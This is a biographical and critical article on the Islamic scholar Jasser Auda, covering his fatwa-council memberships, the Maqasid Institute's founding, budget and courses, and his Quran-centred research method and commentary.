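As deputy director, Auda also explained the Arab uprisings. Dreyer (2012) interviewed him that March for *Jasser Auda call to renew the interpretation of the Koran*, and Auda said that voters had chosen Islamists to bring them social justice and would drop them at the next election if they failed.

He developed the point that September in a lecture at George Mason University in Virginia about Egypt's dispute over whether the new constitution should separate religious rulings from civil matters. Secular liberals and literalist Islamists had begun far apart, but Auda argued that the presidential election forced them together because only a united front could stop the army from reversing the revolution. The Ali Vural Ak Center for Global Islamic Studies reports in *Fall Lecture Series starts with talk by Jasser Auda* that he said liberals had accepted some Islamic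 ideas, while Islamists had moved from specific rules towards the purposes behind them. The two sides agreed on the slogan "a civil state with an Islamic reference". He then tried to work out what the slogan would mean for marriage and divorce, finance, and state sponsorship of the pilgrimage to Mecca.

This political bargain based on maqasid did not last. The constitution that Egyptians approved in December 2012 kept an older clause making the "principles" of Sharia the main source of legislation. A new article defined those principles by the sources and rules of the Sunni schools, which moved the text back towards traditional fiqh. By then many liberals and the churches had walked out of the drafting assembly. The army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013.

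Auda concluded in his lecture that Egyptians had laid the groundwork for a more inclusive system. In his later tribute to Barzinji, he concedes that "anti-revolutionary forces" won this round but still thinks that maqasid could guide the next wave of change. The Egyptian case gives some reason to doubt this, because a purpose can unite people who disagree about rules only until they have to write those rules down.

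### Leaving the centre

Auda was still deputy director when the bioethics seminar closed in January 2013, but it is unclear when he left. The CV of his successor, the Belgian scholar of Islamic thought Chauki Lazhar, dates Lazhar's term as deputy director from January 2013 to July 2021, which suggests that Auda left almost at once. But Lazhar also lists a post as research coordinator at the centre from January 2013 to January 2015. He may have used his senior title for his whole time there, so Auda could have stayed longer. Auda continued to teach for a time after he left the post, since CILE's profile describes his deputy directorship in the past tense and his teaching on maqasid in the present.

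By his own account, Auda was already looking for a larger platform. In 2012 Barzinji invited him to move to Virginia and set up programmes on maqasid at IIIT, but after consulting others at the institute, Barzinji could offer only a visiting scholar's post limited to research. They met in Doha in 2013 and discussed two other plans, a research centre for maqasid studies at Qatar Foundation and a branch of IIIT in Qatar.

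Auda writes that both ideas "did not meet success in the Doha decision-making circles", but he does not name the decision-makers or give a reason. One obvious difficulty was that a second centre would have overlapped with CILE, which Qatar Foundation had just opened and whose stated aims already included the higher objectives of Islam. Auda then proposed an independent centre in Britain. When Barzinji asked how he would pay for it, Auda said he would send him a proposal. This idea led to the Maqasid Institute.

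### What a fatwa council does

Auda's biographies also connect him with four bodies of scholars, at least three of which issue collective fatwas as a main part of their work. A fatwa council is a standing group of jurists who answer questions together, a practice known as collective ijtihad. This practice spread in the twentieth century, partly because questions about organ transplants or mortgages require knowledge that few jurists have. Typically, the council receives a question, members or outside experts write papers on it, and the members debate these and adopt a written opinion by agreement or by vote.

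Voting helps most when the members think independently. Suppose nine scholars each have a 60 per cent chance of getting a question of fact right, such as whether a treatment is safe. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 73 per cent of the time. If eight of them simply follow the chairman, the figure falls to 60 per cent. The same applies to agreement between councils. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, for example, chaired both the European council and the international union to which Auda belonged, so a shared opinion of the two bodies was weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would have been.

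A council's vote also does not amount to *ijma*, the classical consensus, usually defined as the agreement of all the qualified jurists of an age. Other jurists remain free to disagree, as do the people who asked for the opinion. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi devoted a book to the difference between a mufti, who gives an opinion on the law, and a judge, whose ruling binds the parties to a case. Members of a modern council act as muftis. India's Supreme Court likewise held in 2014 that fatwas have no legal force and that nobody may impose one on an unwilling person.

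### The European and North American councils

The Federation of Islamic Organisations in Europe set up the European Council for Fatwa and Research in London in 1997, and the council later made Dublin its base. It aims to bring together scholars who live in Europe and give Muslim minorities there common answers. Membership proves little about a member's own views, because the council adopts opinions by absolute majority when it cannot reach unanimity. Members who disagree may have their objections recorded, and members may also publish their own fatwas outside the council's name.

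In its best-known decision, from 1999, the council allowed Muslims in Europe to buy a home with an ordinary mortgage, despite the Islamic ban on interest, if they had no other way to own one. The majority relied on a maxim that a pressing need can count as a necessity, and so lift a prohibition, and on an old Hanafi opinion that relaxed the rules on contracts in non-Muslim countries. Some members dissented. The argument uses the same ranking of needs and necessities as the theory of maqasid, but there is no sign that Auda, then still publishing as an engineer, had a part in it. CILE describes him as a member but does not give the date he joined or name any opinion he worked on.

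The Fiqh Council of North America grew out of a committee of the Muslim Students Association, in which Auda had been active. It took its present name in 1986 and advises the Islamic Society of North America and Muslims in general. Taha al-Alwani, one of Auda's teachers, chaired it for years. The Muslim Association of Canada lists Auda as an executive member, again without giving dates.

IIUM lists a 2020 article on organ donation in the journal *Transplantation Direct*, which Auda wrote with Aasim Padela, an American physician and bioethicist. It sets out the council's position that donation is permissible under certain conditions. Muslim opponents of donation argue that the body belongs to God and remains inviolable after death, so no one may give away any part of it. Supporters answer that saving a life is among the highest purposes of the law. The article shows that Auda helped to explain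 and defend the council's opinion, but it is weaker evidence that he shaped the decision.

He has also worked on fatwas outside the councils. IIUM lists a 2018 contribution to an IIIT forum on orphan care and legal adoption. The subject is delicate because the Quran tells Muslims to call adopted children after their natural fathers, while adoption under Western law usually replaces one set of legal parents with another.

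### The Indian academy and the international union

Qazi Mujahidul Islam Qasmi, an Indian jurist, founded the Islamic Fiqh Academy of India in Delhi in the late 1980s. The academy sends scholars and muftis around the country a questionnaire on a new problem, collects their written answers, and holds a seminar that adopts resolutions. It is separate from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, which belongs to an organisation of Muslim states.

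Accounts of Auda's role in India conflict. CILE lists the academy among the places where he had been a professor, the Muslim Association of Canada calls him a fellow, and islamicknowledge.ca calls him a former fellow. A fellowship is more likely, since the academy is not a university. A photograph on his website records a June 2011 visit to a different institution, the Nadwat al-Ulama seminary in Lucknow. In the Barzinji essay, Auda writes that legal thinking in the subcontinent remains largely Hanafi and has yet to make active use of maqasid, though younger scholars are translating books on the subject.

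The International Union of Muslim Scholars is more a membership association than a fatwa council. Al-Qaradawi led its founding in 2004, and it later settled in Doha. It counts its members in the tens of thousands and issues political statements as well as religious opinions. Gulf Times described Auda in 2012 as a founding member who sat on the executive board, and CILE adds that he headed the committee for *dawah*, the work of inviting people to Islam. Neither source gives the length of his term or connects him with a particular opinion.

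The United Arab Emirates put the union on a list of terrorist organisations in November 2014. The union said it was astonished, rejected the description and asked the government to reconsider. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Bahrain and the Emirates jointly listed it in November 2017, during their boycott of Qatar, and accused it of using Islamic discourse as a cover for terrorism. The union denied this too. The four states also listed eleven individuals in that announcement, but not Auda.

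Members have also left the union over its public role. Abdallah Bin Bayyah, who had endorsed Auda's 2007 book and attended the Doha seminar as the union's vice-chairman, resigned later in 2013, saying that his work for reconciliation called for a different kind of language.

It is unclear whether Auda still belongs to any of the four bodies. The Muslim Association of Canada describes all four affiliations in the present tense, and islamicknowledge.ca does the same for all but the Indian academy. Neither biography is dated. Auda's website now mentions only that he "has been a member of several Islamic scholarly councils", without naming them, and IIUM's current profile omits the councils.

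## The Maqasid Institute and the later work on the Quran

Auda found his first base for the new plan in South Africa. By Auda's account, Jamal Barzinji gave a copy of the book on systems in 2009 to Ebrahim Rasool, a South African politician, who thought it could help balance Islamic principles with the needs of modern government. Auda describes Rasool as Cape Town's governor at the time, but Rasool had been premier of the Western Cape province until 2008, so either the date or the title is wrong. The two men met in Los Angeles in 2012 and began to lecture together.

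Rasool was also a former chancellor of the International Peace College South Africa, a Muslim college in Cape Town. He invited Auda to set up a graduate school and an honours degree there, which in South Africa is a year of study after the bachelor's. They took the project to Barzinji and proposed an Al-Shatibi Chair of Maqasid Studies. Barzinji recommended it to the board of IIIT shortly before he died in September 2015. The board treated this as his last wish and paid for one year.

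Auda held the chair by May 2016, when he spoke beside Rasool at a convention in Baltimore. The conference report, *The International Institute of Islamic Thought Intellectual Panels*, gives him the title, and IIUM still uses it. In the essay on Barzinji, which mentions no dated event after July 2022, he counts more than 100 honours graduates and 12 master's students then writing their theses.

### Founding and leadership

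At the end of 2015, Auda and Basma Abdelgafar drew up the plan for the Maqasid Institute. Abdelgafar, a public policy specialist who had worked for the Canadian federal government, became the institute's vice president. According to a biography from ILEM, a research association in Istanbul, she was the founding head of a master's programme in public policy at the Qatar faculty where Auda taught, and she helped develop graduate studies at the South African college.

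Auda writes that the founders first registered the institute in Britain, with help from Sharif Banna, who later edited Auda's 2021 book, and that the institute has been registered in the United States since 2017. Rasool was the first chairman of its board. The Muslim Association of Canada says the institute is also registered in Malaysia and Indonesia. These registrations probably belong to the local offices, which the Maqasid Institute's *2023 Annual Report & the Year Ahead* calls independent.

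Auda's title varies from one biography to another, mostly because it changed. AbeBooks' *Jasser Auda*, a bookseller's profile from about the time of his Carleton post, lists him as executive director of an institute in London. Barzinji's son Zaid, an economist, took a course with Auda in 2017 and then became executive director. Auda signed the 2023 report as president. More recently, Indiana University's *Dr. Zaid Barzinji* lists Zaid as president, and the Maqasid Institute announced Auda as "Founding Chairman" for a conference in August 2026. Zaid therefore seems to run the institute now, while Auda remains its leading thinker.

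### Courses, money and members

The institute mainly teaches Auda's method. In 2023, by its own count, nearly 150 people took the basic course, more than 60 joined two courses in Arabic, and close to 100 spent seven months in a programme of reflection on the Quran.

The institute does this on a small budget, planned at $281,400 for 2023, including $194,000 for salaries. Donors had promised $195,000, and the institute expected teaching to earn only $7,000, or about $23 for each of those roughly 310 places. A committee later advised it to price its courses properly and concentrate on the United States, Britain and Canada.

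The research network is harder to assess. In his essay on Barzinji, Auda reports over 1,000 researchers from more than 60 countries, a figure that may date from 2022. The Maqasid Institute's *About Us* lists about 1,000 members, including more than 250 senior researchers with doctorates, while Indiana University gives a figure of over 1,000 from more than 55 countries. The 2023 budget set aside $1,000 for the network, roughly a dollar per member. Membership may not involve much activity, since according to the annual report the economics and finance group "mostly stayed dormant" that year.

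The institute also publishes the *Journal of Contemporary Maqasid Studies*, which it describes as peer-reviewed. The journal published two issues in 2023, with Zaid Barzinji as managing editor. The institute then cut its budget from $18,900 to $2,500 for 2024 as it shifted its focus to teaching.

The institute has attracted some outside interest. The report says that four Indonesian universities signed agreements on joint research and teaching, and ISTAC, the Malaysian institute where Auda works, helped to organise the 2026 conference. But some of the attention comes from people or institutions connected to Auda. Subhani's *Book Review* (2023) calls Auda's 2021 book "remarkable", and Subhani appears to be the director of the Maqasid Institute's Indian office. Another *Book Review* appeared in *Al-Shajarah*, ISTAC's own journal.

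### From systems theory to the Quran

*Re-envisioning Islamic Scholarship* (Auda, 2021) sets out what Auda calls the Maqasid Methodology. He first wrote the book in Arabic. In the preface he recalls that about five years earlier he had to choose between developing systems philosophy further and rereading the Quran and the Prophet's example in search of a method. He prayed for guidance and then dreamed of the Prophet sitting in a mosque, reading the Quran, which convinced him to choose the rereading. Jamal Barzinji had given him similar advice after they prayed together one night in Ramadan.

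Auda now treats the 2007 book as an earlier attempt at renewal. He came to think that usul al-fiqh was too narrow, even for making law, and that scholars should look for the purposes of the Quran as a whole. He also uses the word fiqh to mean deep understanding in any field, as he believes early Muslims did, so a doctor or an economist could practise it.

*Advancing Scientific Research with the New Maqasid Methodology*, a guide by Rafikov, the institute's vice president for research, lists five faults that the method should cure. The first four are copying predecessors, treating texts and issues in fragments, relying on contradictory sources, and taking knowledge apart until revelation loses its authority. The fifth, "apologism", means adopting the concepts and aims of other worldviews in ways that may compromise Islam. Auda's 2007 book looks open to this charge, since it took its main ideas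 from Western systems theorists and its measure of progress from the United Nations.

A researcher who follows the new method begins with a purpose that the Quran endorses. Auda prefers this to starting with a problem, because people can define problems badly. He says a rich society that measures its problems in economic terms may think it has solved them all, while its members lose faith and interest in life.

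The researcher then reads the whole Quran repeatedly, noting whatever bears on the purpose and connecting it with hadith. Auda calls these readings "cycles of reflection" and considers them the only indispensable step. He does not let the researcher pick out convenient verses in advance. The researcher puts the notes into a framework of seven elements, which Auda draws as a mind map, and then critically studies existing scholarship and real-world conditions. In the last step, the researcher forms general principles and uses them to judge benefit and harm in particular cases. The order of the steps can vary.

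Auda's chart for family law shows what the elements look like:

| Element | What the researcher looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | The terms in which revelation describes the subject | Marriage, divorce, custody |
| Objectives | The ends it sets | Rectifying the earth |
| Values | The qualities it praises | Generosity |
| Commands | What it requires or forbids | "Spend according to your means" |
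| Universal laws | Regular patterns in life and history | Ease comes to those who are heedful of God |
| Groups | The people involved | Spouses, children, arbiters |
| Proofs | Signs and forms of reasoning | A state of affairs continues until something changes it |

Auda says he found these elements by reflecting on revelation, especially on the names and attributes of God. Yet the family-law chart also includes purposefulness, wholeness, openness and multidimensionality, four of the six features from 2007. *Maqasid as an Integrated Framework* (Auda, 2025) starts from connectivity, "wholism" and emergence, which are just as familiar in systems theory. It makes the Quran and the Prophet's example the ruling principle, so his ideas have changed less than the authority he gives for them.

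### A divorced woman's home

An old dispute shows how the family-law chart might work. Jurists disagree about whether a man who has irrevocably divorced his wife must house her during the waiting period, usually about three months, before she may remarry. Auda's chart gives only the framework, so the later steps here are an illustration.

The researcher might take justice between the spouses as the purpose. With this in mind, the researcher would find in the Quran the command not to drive divorced women out of their homes (65:1), which is on Auda's chart, and the command to spend according to one's means (65:7). The researcher would then use the framework to connect both commands with the value of generosity and the interests of any children.

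The difficulty comes from a hadith in which Fatima bint Qays, whose husband had divorced her irrevocably, reported that the Prophet awarded her neither housing nor maintenance. Auda holds that an authentic report cannot contradict the Quranic framework, and that a qualified scholar may therefore reject a narration that does. Umar reasoned in much the same way when he refused to set aside the Quran on the word of a woman who might have misremembered.

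Fatima replied that the same verse says God may afterwards bring about something new. She took this to mean a reconciliation, which was no longer possible for her, and concluded that the verse was about revocable divorces. The critical study would find that the schools still disagree. The Hanafis require housing and maintenance, the Malikis and Shafi'is require housing but maintenance only if the woman is pregnant, and the Hanbalis follow Fatima. The study would also examine where divorced women live today and what they can afford.

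A researcher could conclude with the principle that divorce should not leave a woman homeless before its legal effects are complete. The principle is humane, and the method helps by bringing housing, money and children into one inquiry. But the jurists disagree about which divorces the verse covers. Arranging the verse among seven elements does not settle whether Fatima read it correctly, so the researcher still needs the older tools of usul al-fiqh.

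### Testing the method

Auda says he used his method to develop the method itself, and he expects readers to find this circular. He replies that he began with only a purpose, and that the other steps emerged as he read and reread. This explains how he arrived at the method, but another reader could start from the same purpose and arrive at a different number of elements. He wants senior scholars to check the work of researchers who rely on translations, and everyone in the network to be able to check everyone else. But these reviewers would share his framework, so they are better placed to notice when someone misuses it than when the framework itself is flawed.

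The institute seems to consider this part of the work unfinished. In its call for papers for the August 2026 conference, it referred to a "gap in developing and demonstrating research methods", including criteria for deciding whether a result is valid.

Auda's treatment of science is a more serious weakness. In 2007 he wanted jurists to hold a scientifically sound worldview, but in 2021 he tested the premises of science against revelation. For example, he denied that the mind lies in the chemistry of the brain, because the Quran places understanding in the heart, "in the chest". He offered the placebo effect as evidence, since it involves no outside chemical. But it often involves chemicals inside the body. Experiments since the 1970s have found that naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, can reduce the pain relief people get from a placebo.

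He also writes that some megalithic structures are many millennia older than humanity, and links them to rational creatures who, in his reading of the Quran, lived before Adam. The oldest known megalithic sites, such as Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, are about 11,500 years old, while *Homo sapiens* is around 300,000 years old.

Auda says he welcomes truthful knowledge from any source and wants open-minded scientific inquiry into these questions. Since the cycles of reflection never end, a researcher could in principle take a scientific result back to the Quran and read a verse differently. But Auda lists popular scientific assumptions he considers false, and in each case he uses revelation to correct the science.

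His advice to fatwa councils has moved in the same direction, away from the Doha centre's pairing of jurists with specialists. Auda now argues that experts, especially those with a secular education, cannot explain complex issues to jurists in brief sessions, and that Islamic scholars must learn to work across disciplines themselves, as the great scholars of the past did. He is right that a short briefing can hide the assumptions behind an expert's advice. However, while a ninth-century scholar could read much of the medicine then available, no jurist today can master both genetics and finance, so longer collaboration with specialists seems more realistic.

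Artificial intelligence is one of the issues Auda has in mind, but he mentions it only in passing, in a list with genetic engineering and social media and as "AI Social Manipulation" in a chart of the world's troubles. Others at the institute have done more on the subject. Its journal published *Maqasid Al-Shari'ah and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and its AI research group ran workshops on writing prompts for academic work. Outside the institute, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Maqāṣid Al-Sharīa's Perspective*, an article in an Indonesian journal, cites his book on systems. The citation shows that writers on AI ethics know his work on law, but it isn't evidence of his views on AI.

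### The Quran commentary

Auda has said that he now works only on the Quran. His main project is an eight-volume commentary, *Tafsir Maqasidi* ("objectives-based exegesis"). According to his website, he began it in 2019 and published six volumes in a trial edition in 2025. The institute dates the launch to 2020, perhaps because it took on the project then. The institute had four volumes by the end of 2023 and expected the rest by 2027.

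A passage in the 2021 book illustrates this way of reading. Auda takes the opening words of the Quran, "In the name of Allah", and follows the word for "name" (*ism*) through the text, to the other names of God, the names God taught Adam, and the false names that people invent without God's authority (53:23). Read this way, the formula, which Muslims recite every day, becomes a statement about where true knowledge comes from. These links are easy to follow because the same word recurs.

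He then suggests a connection with *wasm*, a mark or token, and so with a verse about people who can read the signs around them (15:75). This suggestion is weaker, because medieval grammarians disagreed about the origin of *ism*. Those in Kufa derived it from the root of *wasm*, but their rivals in Basra derived it from a root meaning "to be high", and most later grammarians agreed with Basra because the plural and the diminutive of *ism* fit that root. Auda's method values connections so highly that it needs a way to reject some of them.

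On 31 January 2026 Auda lectured on the objectives of the Quran at the Doha headquarters of the International Union of Muslim Scholars (IUMS). The event report, IUMS's *Doha*, calls him a member of the board of trustees, so he still belongs to at least one of the scholarly bodies in his older biographies. In July, according to the Huffaz Leadership Programme's *Courtesy Visit to Professor Dr. Jasser Auda, ISTAC IIUM (Jalan Duta)* (2026), organisers at his Malaysian university asked him to help make the purposes of the Quran part of its weekly routine. Two volumes of the commentary were still to come after the 2025 edition, and the institute had expected the grant for the work to end after 2024.
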